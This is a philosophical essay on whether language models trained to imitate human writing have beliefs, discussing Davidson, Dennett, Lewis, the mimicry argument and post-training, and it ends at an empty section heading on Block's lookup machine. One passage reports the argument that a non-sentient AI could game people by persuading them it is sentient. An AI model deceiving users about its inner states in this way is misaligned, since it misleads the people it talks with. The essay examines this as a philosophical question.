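# Human-text imitation and over-generous attribution of beliefs to language models

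## What does interpretationism say a belief is?

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person, an animal or a machine has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to explain how it behaves. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the main versions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with human beings in mind. More recently, philosophers have applied the view to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from an enormous amount of human writing how to produce more text of the same kind, so in print they behave much as believers do. Whether that makes them believers depends a good deal on what exactly interpretationism is.

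A belief is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, which is an attitude someone takes to a proposition, such as the proposition that it is raining. Desires and intentions are attitudes too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the kind of attitude matters, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Beliefs also come in degrees. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

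Interpretationists start from the practice of making sense of what people do and say, and ask what that practice tracks. Many people naturally picture belief differently, with no special role for interpretation. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares this picture to infection. You either have the virus or you don't, and an observer who goes by your symptoms is making an educated guess about something inside you. Likewise, you either believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and a good enough science of the brain could in principle determine which, even if you refused to talk.

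### Radical interpretation

Davidson called the purest case of that practice radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a speaker and knows neither his language nor what he thinks. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist then tries the word out on the stranger when other rabbits are present and when an owl is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Quine's linguist pairs foreign sentences with sentences of her own, while Davidson's interpreter pairs them with the conditions in the world under which they are true.

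In Davidson's example, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet" while it is raining. The interpreter knows no German, but she can see the rain and hear the sounds he makes. If she can also tell that he is presenting the sentence as true, which she can often do without knowing what it means, she still has to work out what he means and what he believes.

Several combinations of meaning and belief could explain why Kurt utters the sentence. It might mean that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is. It might mean that the sun is shining, and Kurt wrongly believes that it is. Or it might mean that the gods are angry, and Kurt takes rain as proof of their anger. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces" because it results from both what the words mean and what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knows only that Kurt holds the sentence true can't work out either one from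 that alone.

Watching Kurt for longer helps less than one might expect. If he says "Es regnet" every time it rains, the sunshine theory still fits, provided that he is wrong about the weather every time. The interpreter rules it out by making an assumption about one of the two unknowns, Kurt's belief. She assumes that Kurt, who is standing in the rain with his eyes open, believes what she would believe in his place, and she can then use that belief to work out what his sentence means.

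She first generalizes that people who share Kurt's language hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining around them. Once she has tested this on enough speakers in enough kinds of weather, she treats it as support for the claim that, in their language, "Es regnet" is true when said by someone at a given time if and only if it is raining around that person at that time. This step requires the assumption again, because she can infer what would make the sentence true from when people accept it only if they are mostly right about the rain.

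As a further check, she must then fit the sentence into a theory of the whole language, in which "regnet" makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. An interpreter who took "regnet" to be about sunshine would soon have to credit Kurt with the belief that sunshine fills gutters and is a reason to carry an umbrella. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes more generally that, since the interpreter cannot start from detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, her theory has to interpret his utterances and specify his beliefs at the same time.

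Once the theory is in place, it allows for mistakes by the speaker. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" on a dry day while a gardener's hose drums on the window behind him. The interpreter can now say that he means what he always means by the sentence, but falsely believes it is raining because he hears the hose.

### The two parts of charity

The interpreter starts from the principle of charity, by which she attributes mostly true and mostly coherent beliefs, so far as the evidence allows. Truth and coherence are separate requirements and serve different purposes.

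The interpreter relies on coherence when she looks for structure in the speaker's language. Suppose Kurt accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" just when he accepts both "Es regnet" and "Es ist kalt". She may conclude that "und" means "and", but only if she assumes he reasons roughly as logic requires. She could not work out what "und" means from someone who accepted a conjunction while rejecting both its halves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson holds that satisfying norms of rationality is a condition of having thoughts at all, so where an interpreter finds too little consistency, there is nothing to interpret. The word "charity" is therefore a little misleading, since the interpreter does not assume rationality out of kindness.

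The demand for truth ties the speaker's beliefs to his surroundings. The interpreter relies on it when she supposes that Kurt has noticed the rain. It applies most strictly to sentences about what is in plain view, and less strictly to theology or ancient history, where a reasonable person may go wrong in many more ways. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, argues that the interpreter should ascribe to the speaker the errors she would have made with his evidence and training, rather than simply maximize agreement with herself. Lewis's improved principle requires that some common method of reasoning lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly her own beliefs, and from the speaker's evidence to roughly the beliefs she ascribes to him. If he has read only dishonest newspapers, for example, she should ascribe false beliefs about the news to him.

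Something can meet the demand for coherence without meeting the demand for truth, and vice versa. A well-made novel is coherent but largely untrue, while a pupil may have learned a hundred true sentences and fail to draw the simplest conclusion from any two of them.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that belief requires charity. He argues that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds could not arise, and they plainly do. This argument will not persuade a philosopher who is happy to be rid of those worries. It also does not solve the interpreter's practical problem, because she still has one observation and two unknowns, and has to assume something about what her subject believes.

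### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter has and what she is trying to achieve. Davidson's interpreter has a speaker's utterances and their circumstances. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the evidence as the sentences that a speaker holds true, or prefers true, in given circumstances. Davidson accepts that rival theories may fit this evidence equally well, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius both record the temperature, and he takes meaning to be whatever structure the successful theories share.

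Dennett makes prediction the centre of the view, and speech becomes one kind of behaviour among others. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its future from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its design calls for, which is how most of us predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. The procedure is simple enough to state:

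1. Work out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do what serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the first step is to attribute to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, if Jones tells me something false, I may believe it because of the many true things I believe about Jones, including that Jones is clever and honest. So charity is built into Dennett's strategy as well.

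Dennett's thesis is that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He applies the stance to a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it would lose a rook, to a clam that keeps its shell shut and, more modestly, to a thermostat. He holds that the stance's success is an objective fact about the things it works on. This is part of his reply to the objection that any strategy could confer such a status, so that there might equally be "astrological systems", whose nature it is to be predictable from their birth dates. Dennett answers that there could have been such systems, but there are none because astrology does not work.

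In *Real Patterns*, Dennett later tried to explain what kind of fact having a belief is by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a physical part of a chair, but it is a good abstract object because it helps us describe real forces. On this approach, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) grants that data are compressible exactly when they contain a pattern, but objects that the practice of data science does not support Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed descriptions of low-level behaviour. If that is right, talking about beliefs is still useful, but Dennett needs another account of why it is more than useful.

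Lewis gives his interpreter far more information. She knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what he is made of, how his parts affect one another, and his entire physical history. From these she must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis draws six constraints on a solution from common sense about persons. One is charity. Another is the Rationalization Principle, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reason for what he does. Lewis puts this in terms of decision theory by saying that nothing else Karl could do at a given time should have higher expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, than what he does.

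A small calculation shows why the interpreter needs both constraints. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. If carrying it reduces his comfort by 1 unit and getting wet would reduce it by 10, then taking it is the better choice whenever his credence in rain is above 0.1. If getting wet would reduce his comfort by only 2, his credence must be above 0.5. From the umbrella alone, the interpreter can't tell whether Karl thinks rain is likely and mildly dislikes getting wet, or thinks it is unlikely but hates getting wet. She has to separate his beliefs from his desires, much as Kurt's interpreter had to separate belief from meaning. If she knows that he has just been looking at black clouds, however, the principle of charity supports giving him a high credence in rain, and she can begin to work out how much he minds getting wet.

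Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech as part of his behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. He objects that a method based on Davidson's gives too much weight to belief as expressed in language and too little to belief as shown in other behaviour. This objection matters more for a subject that only produces text than it did for Karl.

Chalmers places Davidson and Dennett in a broadly behaviourist tradition which, he says, has gradually given way to programs like Lewis's. The difference could matter for two beings that behave alike in every circumstance but differ internally or in their histories. Dennett's test gives the same result for both. Lewis's problem leaves room for different results because the physical facts differ, but whether Lewis would reach different results depends on his constraints, which mostly concern behaviour, evidence and speech.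 His principle of charity does take Karl's history of evidence into account. Lewis later looked beyond Karl himself as well. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", suited to Karl only if Karl were the only being of his kind.

### When attitudes explain well

All three versions need some standard for a good interpretation, since with enough ingenuity one can attribute beliefs and desires to anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use three criteria. An explanation that appeals to such attitudes should be accurate, meaning that its predictions are right often enough. It should be powerful, meaning that it yields predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently. And it should be tractable, meaning that the predictions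 are easy to derive.

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a very tractable explanation, but it predicts almost nothing, because we can tell that the apple has this desire only from the fact that it falls. Gravity is harder to calculate with but far more accurate and powerful. Desires and beliefs are more useful for explaining why a woman buys a cup of coffee. If she wants coffee and believes that buying it is the best way to get some, we can predict that she will not want more after several cups, and that she may well want coffee again tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behavior more accurately and over a wider range, but nobody could derive those predictions. Explaining her behavior by her beliefs and desires gives up some accuracy and power but is much more tractable.

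People meet this standard even though beliefs and desires don't explain everything they do. Beliefs and desires do not explain why people shiver, and they give the wrong result for slips of the tongue, but enough of the rest of people's behaviour fits. Interpreting something as having attitudes does not show that it has them, and a whole community can be wrong. Ancient animists may have thought that an apple's desire explained its fall well, but they were mistaken. ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, could fool someone for an hour without having any attitudes, because its stock of prepared responses explains both its successes and its blunders better than attitudes would.

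The standard does not set a threshold. Lederman and Mahowald require that an explanation do "sufficiently well" on the three marks together, and they allow that this may depend on the rival explanations. Tractability also seems to depend on who is doing the deriving. Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by physics alone. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, he replies that such a being would find an ordinary person's successful predictions marvellous and inexplicable, because it would have missed a pattern that was there. That is a fair reply about people, whose pattern of attitudes nobody seriously doubts, but it gives less guidance where the existence of the pattern is in dispute.

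### Language models, and two claims about belief

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. A program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network on a vast body of human writing and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The model learns to rate "umbrella" as a likely continuation of "Because it was raining, she opened her" because that is how people write. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its answers, or on tasks with checkable results, such as sums and computer programs.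 A pretrained model given a question may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, but after post-training it usually answers.

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists have a case for attributing attitudes to language models. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The training data and the weights correctly explain this behaviour, but no one can easily derive predictions from them. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu to be a French historian is much easier to use and predicts most of the behaviour correctly. A sceptic can offer a third explanation, the imitation explanation, which is that the model produces what human writers would have written about a professor of French history, without any belief of its own.

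The damage this does depends on which of two claims one makes about behaviour and belief. The evidential claim is that interpretable behaviour is a sign of belief, as a rash is a sign of measles, and that belief is something further. The constitutive claim is that believing consists in being interpretable in the right way, as being a triangle consists in having three straight sides. Interpretationism is the constitutive claim. Lewis asks of Karl's attitudes, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and is explicit that he is not asking how we could find out about them. Quine's doubts about meaning are of the same kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concludes that there is no determinate meaning to know, not merely that meaning is hard to discover.

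Imitation threatens the evidential claim because it offers another explanation for the behaviour. How strongly a piece of behaviour supports belief depends on how much likelier it is if the system has the belief than if it lacks it. Suppose a system with beliefs about rain would talk sensibly about rain with a probability of 0.9, and a system without them would do so with a probability of 0.01. Hearing such talk then multiplies the odds of belief by 90. If training on human writing raises the second probability to 0.6, the same talk multiplies the odds by only 1.5. These figures are invented, but any increase in the second probability weakens the evidence if the first stays the same. Anyone who, like Dennett's realist, thinks having a belief is like having a virus should therefore discount a model's fluent text as evidence of belief, perhaps heavily.

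This objection does not directly threaten the constitutive claim. If believing consists in being interpretable, there is no further state that the behaviour might fail to indicate, and an account of where the behaviour came from does not by itself show that anything is missing. A sample of behaviour can still mislead, since a model may talk sensibly about Lu in one conversation and contradict itself in the next ten. Lederman and Mahowald accept that inconsistency on that scale, if it ran through every topic, would leave the model with no beliefs at all. If the model is more consistent than that, a critic who appeals to imitation has two options. She can argue that imitation explains the behaviour better by the interpretationist's own standard, which would mean that the model lacks beliefs but would not count against interpretationism. Or she can concede that attitudes explain the behaviour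 very well, insist that the model still has no beliefs, and conclude that interpretationism is false.

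## Why does training on human writing make a model so easy to interpret?

Whichever option she takes, the critic relies on the claim that imitation explains the sensible things a language model writes. She has a good case for pretraining, because at that stage developers minimize, up to a constant, the distance between how the model continues a text and how humans do.

### What pretraining minimizes

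Developers call the pieces of text that a model predicts tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. The model's loss at any point in the text depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p_θ(next token | preceding text)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. Pretraining adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the whole body of text.

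To see how low the average can go, consider all the occasions on which human writers have reached some stretch of text c, and let q(w | c) be the proportion who continue with the token w. The average loss after c is

−Σ q(w | c) log p_θ(w | c)

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits this into two parts:

−Σ q log q + Σ q log (q / p_θ)

The term −Σ q log q is the entropy of human text after c, which measures how unpredictable the writers are at that point. It does not contain θ, so training can't change it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the writers and the model, −Σ q ln (p_θ / q). This divergence is never negative, because ln x never exceeds x − 1, so Σ q ln (p_θ / q) is at most Σ (p_θ − q) = 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when the model gives every token the same probability as the writers do.

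This holds after every stretch of text, so the average loss equals the entropy of human text plus the divergence between human text and the model. A model with the lowest possible loss would produce each continuation of any text as often as people do. Real models fall short of this, partly because most long stretches of text occur only once, so the model has to estimate how people would continue them from how people continued similar ones.

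An example shows which predictions get the lowest loss. Suppose that 90 per cent of writers follow "The capital of California is" with Sacramento, 5 per cent with Los Angeles and 5 per cent with San Francisco. (The figures are invented, and each city counts as one token.) The entropy of this distribution is 0.57 bits, and three possible models compare as follows.

| Model | Sacramento | Los Angeles | San Francisco | Average loss (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
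|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Almost always right | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Matches the writers | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0 |

The model that is almost always right does nearly as badly as the unsure one, because its loss is about 10 bits each time a writer makes a mistake. Pretraining favours true answers only to the extent that people write them. A model can lower its loss further by recognising what kind of text it is continuing, since encyclopaedias get the capital right more often than stories about lost tourists do. But its loss falls because it predicts each kind of writer better, including their mistakes.

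### How an imitator comes to satisfy charity

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and coherent. The people who wrote the training text fit that assumption fairly well. They are usually right about plain matters of fact, they seldom contradict themselves within a page, and when one of them asks a question, the next usually answers it. A model that writes as they do will fit the assumption too, although nobody trained it to do so.

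The coherence of a model's text extends beyond neighbouring words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the token losses add up to the loss on the whole text. If a model matches human writers at every token, it also matches them over whole pages, including their tendency to keep later sentences consistent with earlier ones.

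Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of California, and it answers "Sacramento". When she asks why she should believe that, it writes that the governor and the state legislature have their offices there, and that Los Angeles is much bigger but is not the seat of government.

An interpreter can easily make sense of this. She attributes to the model the true belief that Sacramento is the capital, and the belief that a capital is where the government sits, which makes the model's stated reason a good one. She may add that the model expects people to confuse the capital with the biggest city. She can then use these beliefs to predict what the model will write next. For example, if the user wants to protest outside the governor's office, the model should direct them to Sacramento.

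Imitation also explains the same behavior without attributing a belief to the model. In human writing, a question about a capital is usually followed by the name of the right city. Once "Sacramento" appears in the conversation, it becomes part of the text that the model continues, and writers who have just named Sacramento rarely go on to argue for Los Angeles. When asked for a reason, they mention the governor and the legislature. The model has learned these regularities.

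Imitation can teach a model only limited coherence. Individual authors are mostly coherent, but the training text as a whole is not, since it includes writing by both astronomers and people who think the earth is flat. We should expect a model trained only to imitate this text to keep to one view within a conversation, but it may take another in the next.

### The mimicry argument

If imitation accounts for the whole exchange about Sacramento, perhaps the exchange is no evidence of anything else. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop this thought with some care, though their subject is consciousness. They start from biology. The viceroy butterfly has wings like those of the monarch, which is toxic, and birds that have learned to avoid monarchs leave viceroys alone. On their account, something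 is a mimic under these conditions:

- It has an outward feature (the viceroy's wing pattern) that resembles an outward feature of some original (the monarch's).
- A receiver (a bird) treats the feature in the original as a sign of an underlying feature (toxicity).
- The best explanation of the mimic's outward feature is how receivers respond to the resemblance, and not the presence of the underlying feature in the mimic.

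A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic in this sense. When people say the word, it usually indicates that they intend to greet someone, and the toy says it because children take it as a greeting. A mimic doesn't have to fool the receiver, and it may even have the feature that the signal usually indicates, as a viceroy butterfly might be toxic to some predator. Imitation alone is not mimicry, so you don't mimic someone by following her steps across a stream to keep your feet dry.

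A consciousness mimic is a mimic whose outward features would indicate consciousness in the original. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cases of mimicry, the outward feature is not normally sufficient grounds for inferring that the mimic has the underlying feature.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics.
3. So, in those systems, we cannot infer consciousness from the outward features that normally indicate it in humans.

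Inference to the best explanation supports (1). Once we know why the viceroy has its wing pattern, we no longer need toxicity to explain it. Pretraining supports (2) because it selects only for similarity to human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that if the texts had been different, the model's answers would have been different even if the world were the same. A change in the world would not have affected the answers unless it also changed the texts.

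The conclusion only blocks one inference and leaves open whether the systems are conscious. In *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works*, Schwitzgebel (2024) gave an earlier, stronger version of the argument. He added the premise that any other argument for a robot's consciousness will be highly contentious for the foreseeable future, and concluded that we are not justified in attributing consciousness to the mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober still doubt that another argument could win general agreement, but they no longer use this as a premise.

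Schwitzgebel and Pober also think we should take the opposite attitude to aliens. If creatures with spacecraft and a complex language arrived, we should assume by default that they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be suspiciously lucky to be the conscious ones. A robot that behaved just as impressively might not deserve the same assumption, because in their view a thing's history affects what we may conclude from its behaviour, whether or not it affects what the thing is.

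I am not sure that pretraining fits their definition as neatly as they suggest.

A mimic needs a receiver, but the pretraining loss involves only text. Schwitzgebel and Pober count readers as the receivers because the designers want output that people will find meaningful. The argument hardly depends on the designers' aims, though. If similarity to human text explains the answer "Sacramento", the answer is weaker evidence of knowledge whether or not the designers had a reader in mind.

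The point about different texts and different worlds also applies to people. A woman in Norway who knows California only from books would name Los Angeles as its capital if all her books did, and we would still credit her with a belief. One difference is that she wants her books to be right and would stop trusting one that kept misleading her. A pretrained model, by contrast, gets the lowest loss by reproducing unreliable writers as faithfully as reliable ones.

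### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar difficulty in an essay on animal sentience for the magazine Aeon. They use the word "gaming" for cases where a system without sentience draws on human writing to copy behaviour that tends to convince people it can feel (YFile, 2023). They argue that a system that feels nothing could still try to persuade users it is sentient, because doing so could serve many of its objectives (quoted in LSE, 2023).

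Gaming can happen without anyone planning to deceive. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that display human expressions of pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A visitor who knew nothing about the project might think he was watching torture. Nobody meant to mislead him, but his ordinary test for pain no longer works, because the engineers programmed the robots to show the signs it relies on.

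Any single sign of sentience in an animal is weak evidence, so researchers look for many different signs. Birch argues that this fails for language models because their training text is full of information about how people judge one another's feelings, so all the signs may appear together without sentience. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it knows what humans find persuasive. Even a model that kept returning to its own feelings, whatever the user asked, would not convince him, because he would suspect a hidden instruction in the prompt or some other goal that the talk of feelings served.

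### From sentience to belief

To apply these arguments to belief, we have to treat belief, rather than consciousness or sentience, as the underlying feature. Schwitzgebel and Pober nearly do this. In one of their examples, a chatbot answers that Sacramento is the capital of California, and they say we can't infer knowledge from its answer.

The claim that a model only mimics belief makes sense if belief is a hidden state that behaviour merely indicates. It fits less well with interpretationism, because mimicry requires the outward feature to be distinct from the underlying one. Schwitzgebel and Pober illustrate this with a raised hand. If you hold up three fingers and I copy you, I really am holding up three fingers. I mimic you only if the gesture indicates something further, such as membership of a club, and I make it to get past the doorkeeper. For an interpretationist, having a belief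 consists in a sufficiently wide and stable pattern of behaviour, so a system that copies the whole pattern has the belief, just as I am really holding up three fingers when I copy you.

A system might copy the answer about Sacramento and little else, so a sample of behaviour doesn't establish that the whole pattern is there. The mimicry argument is therefore a good reason not to conclude much about belief from a short conversation, but it doesn't justify denying belief to a system that keeps up the pattern wherever we look.

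Schwitzgebel's own account of belief supports this. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he holds that facts near the surface determine what a thing believes, and he counts Davidson and Dennett as allies. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and so on. Brain states and causal history matter only if those dispositions depend on them.

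Unlike a behaviourist, Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions, so a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer. For such systems he suggests the term "belief*", which covers only the behavioural dispositions. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on it when it is relevant to something else. The mimicry argument casts doubt on whether a model has experiences, so it can also cast doubt on whether the model has beliefs in his full sense. It is a much weaker objection to belief*, which a system can have however it acquired its dispositions.

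The gaming problem changes more when it is applied to belief instead of sentience. Birch sometimes describes the rival to sentience as a system that knows what we find persuasive and has the goal of persuading us. This hypothesis can compete with sentience but not with belief, because a system with that knowledge and that goal already has attitudes. Anyone who wants to explain away apparent beliefs as gaming has to use the version that assumes no such knowledge or goal, in which the system shows signs of belief because its training text contained them, just as the robotic patients grimace because engineers programmed them to.

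### Does imitation make belief superfluous?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that appeal to how a model came about or how it produces its output, and sorts them by what the appeal is supposed to do. According to a superfluity argument, belief might explain the model's behaviour, but we don't need it because training or mechanism already does. The appeal to imitation is usually an argument of this kind. According to an exclusion argument, belief could not be the explanation, because the model lacks something that belief requires, such as a history of communicating with others. Exclusion arguments depend on substantive and disputed claims about what mental states require, including the causal-history condition.

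Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a superfluity argument must meet two conditions. The explanations with and without mental states must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the one without mental states must be better.

They doubt that explaining a model's behavior by its mechanism usually competes with explaining it by beliefs. We can explain why someone waved by her wish to greet a friend or by the activity of her nerves, and few people think the nerves make the wish redundant. "It's only multiplying matrices" similarly describes a model's mechanism. Anyone who thinks this rules out the model's beliefs has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out ours.

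Much the same goes for the claim that a model is "only predicting the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this describes a huge variety of tasks, including arithmetic, as in "2 + 2 =", and logic, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model may learn to do either because that helps it predict. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this can happen. If the easiest way for a butterfly to grow a monarch's wings were to make a toxic chemical, the mimic would be toxic too, and a model might likewise come to imitate people by acquiring internal states like theirs. They conclude only that we would need a separate argument to show that a model has done so.

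An interpretationist has even less reason to see a conflict between explaining a model's behaviour by its training and attributing beliefs to it. Training explains how the model came to behave as it does, while attributing beliefs describes the pattern in that behaviour. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and an account of how a carpenter built a chair does not conflict with the claim that its centre of gravity lies just below the seat.

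Consciousness may be an exception, because Grzankowski and colleagues grant that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly does compete with real experience as an explanation of why a model reports experiences. They are close to Schwitzgebel and Pober on that point, but the two groups differ on where to start with other mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute them to a system that appears to have a mind until someone gives a good reason not to, while Schwitzgebel and Pober think that knowing how developers trained the system can be such a reason.

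If the two explanations do compete, the argument for imitation is that it is simpler, because it doesn't require beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and that these are not. One can explain anything a model has written as next-token prediction, but that explanation doesn't help predict what the model will write in the future. The hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe is more informative because it makes a testable prediction. If the model passes one test of that ability, it should pass others.

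This is a strong reply to "it's only predicting the next token", but a weaker one to the critic's version of the imitation explanation. That version does make a real prediction, which is that the model will write what human writers would have written, but it is hard to derive anything specific from it without mentioning beliefs. To work out what reason the chatbot will give for its answer about Sacramento, the critic has to ask what reason a person who believed that Sacramento was the capital would give. She still relies on the belief but attributes it to an imaginary author instead of the model, so her explanation is no easier to use than the one she wanted to replace.

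The two explanations predict different answers where human writers disagree. If one writer in ten gets the capital of California wrong, a perfect imitator will get it wrong about one time in ten when we repeatedly ask it afresh, whereas someone who believes that it is Sacramento will say so every time. An error rate that matched the writers' would favour imitation by the interpretationist's own standard.

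### Is the verdict fixed in advance?

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro makes a less friendly reply about intelligence. Gilestro, who studies insect brains, thinks that people who call a performance mere imitation are often protecting a conclusion they had already reached. They are sure that a certain kind of thing can't have some capacity, so when it does what would count as evidence of that capacity in anything else, they reclassify the evidence.

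One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical verse. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and attested that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. No poem could have changed his mind, because he had already decided, from his view of Africans, what any poem of hers would show. Gilestro insists that the parallel with language models is only in the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs are not comparable.

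Gilestro asks sceptics to say what a system would have to do before they stopped calling its behaviour mimicry. They have to set the criterion beforehand, it has to be usable in practice, and it has to count in favour of a human or an animal as well. Gilestro also puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose that "real" intelligence requires some essence, and that everything we could observe about a system's behaviour and workings is equally likely with or without that essence. Then no observation can shift our view of whether the essence is present.

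Some sceptics deserve this criticism, but Schwitzgebel and Pober do not seem to be among them. They don't conclude that language models lack consciousness, and they say their argument would no longer apply if developers trained models mainly by having them pursue goals in the world. Gilestro concedes that how a system was built is evidence about it. He imagines the same language model arriving on an alien probe, with nothing known about its training, and thinks many readers would then find it more likely to be intelligent. Schwitzgebel and Pober would say those readers are right to treat the two cases differently.

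The charge also fails against some sceptics whose minds no behaviour could change. Gilestro sees a sign of the trap when a conclusion follows from what a thing is, regardless of what it does. But a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from, and someone who says so is not being dogmatic. Similarly, a philosopher might think that a belief about Sacramento requires some connection with Sacramento. She may be mistaken, but she isn't appealing to an undetectable essence, since we can find out whether the connection exists. Gilestro does accept this sort of worry as legitimate when the sceptic spells out what would satisfy it.

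### What post-training changes

So far the imitation has been that of a pretrained model, and the models people use have had a good deal of training since. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In one common version, they maximize the average score minus β times the divergence of the new model from the pretrained one, where β sets how strongly they discourage change. The best possible result has a simple form:

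new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^5, or about 148. A model that named Sacramento 90 per cent of the time will now do so 99.9 per cent of the time, and one that solved a hard problem once in a thousand attempts will now solve it about 13 per cent of the time. Being more accurate than human writers now raises the model's score, whereas during pretraining it raised the loss.

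Pretraining still matters because each answer's new probability is a multiple of its old one. An answer the pretrained model would never give still has zero probability. But the model now gives one answer rather than another partly because that answer is correct, and not only because people would have written it.

The effect of post-training depends on where the scores come from. When people rate answers, the model learns to write what its readers respond well to. This makes it more of a mimic in Schwitzgebel and Pober's sense, because a receiver's reactions now shape what it does. When a program checks a calculation or runs code, no reader's reaction is involved. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this sort of post-training makes models less than pure mimics, but they maintain that models produce text we can interpret mainly because of the patterns from pretraining.

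Mathematics provides a test of how much is left for imitation to explain. Gilestro reports that Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five. Mathematicians checked these and found them correct, and one later went through a computer proof assistant. Feng and colleagues also searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had unintentionally copied a solution from its training text.

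If the solutions are new, the agent was not reproducing anything a human had written. The critic can still correctly say that the agent wrote what a mathematician would have written if she had solved the problem, but we can't use that to predict the proof without doing the mathematics. Pretraining explains the proof's readable English and standard notation much better than it explains the proof's validity.

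An agent that has proved a new theorem may also tell its user that it enjoyed the problem, and the proof doesn't make imitation of human writing a worse explanation of that remark. Interpreters therefore have to judge separately for each subject how much imitation explains. Imitation and training for accuracy both lead a model to name Sacramento as the capital of California, so interpreters can't tell from the answer alone which is responsible.

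## Do machines that only look up or copy answers refute interpretationism?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a stored list and responds sensibly to anything anyone types. An interpreter who can't tell belief from imitation in one of its answers would do no better by asking more questions. If the machine has no beliefs, then behaving exactly as a believer would is not enough to make something a believer, and interpretationism seems to be false.

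### Block's machine

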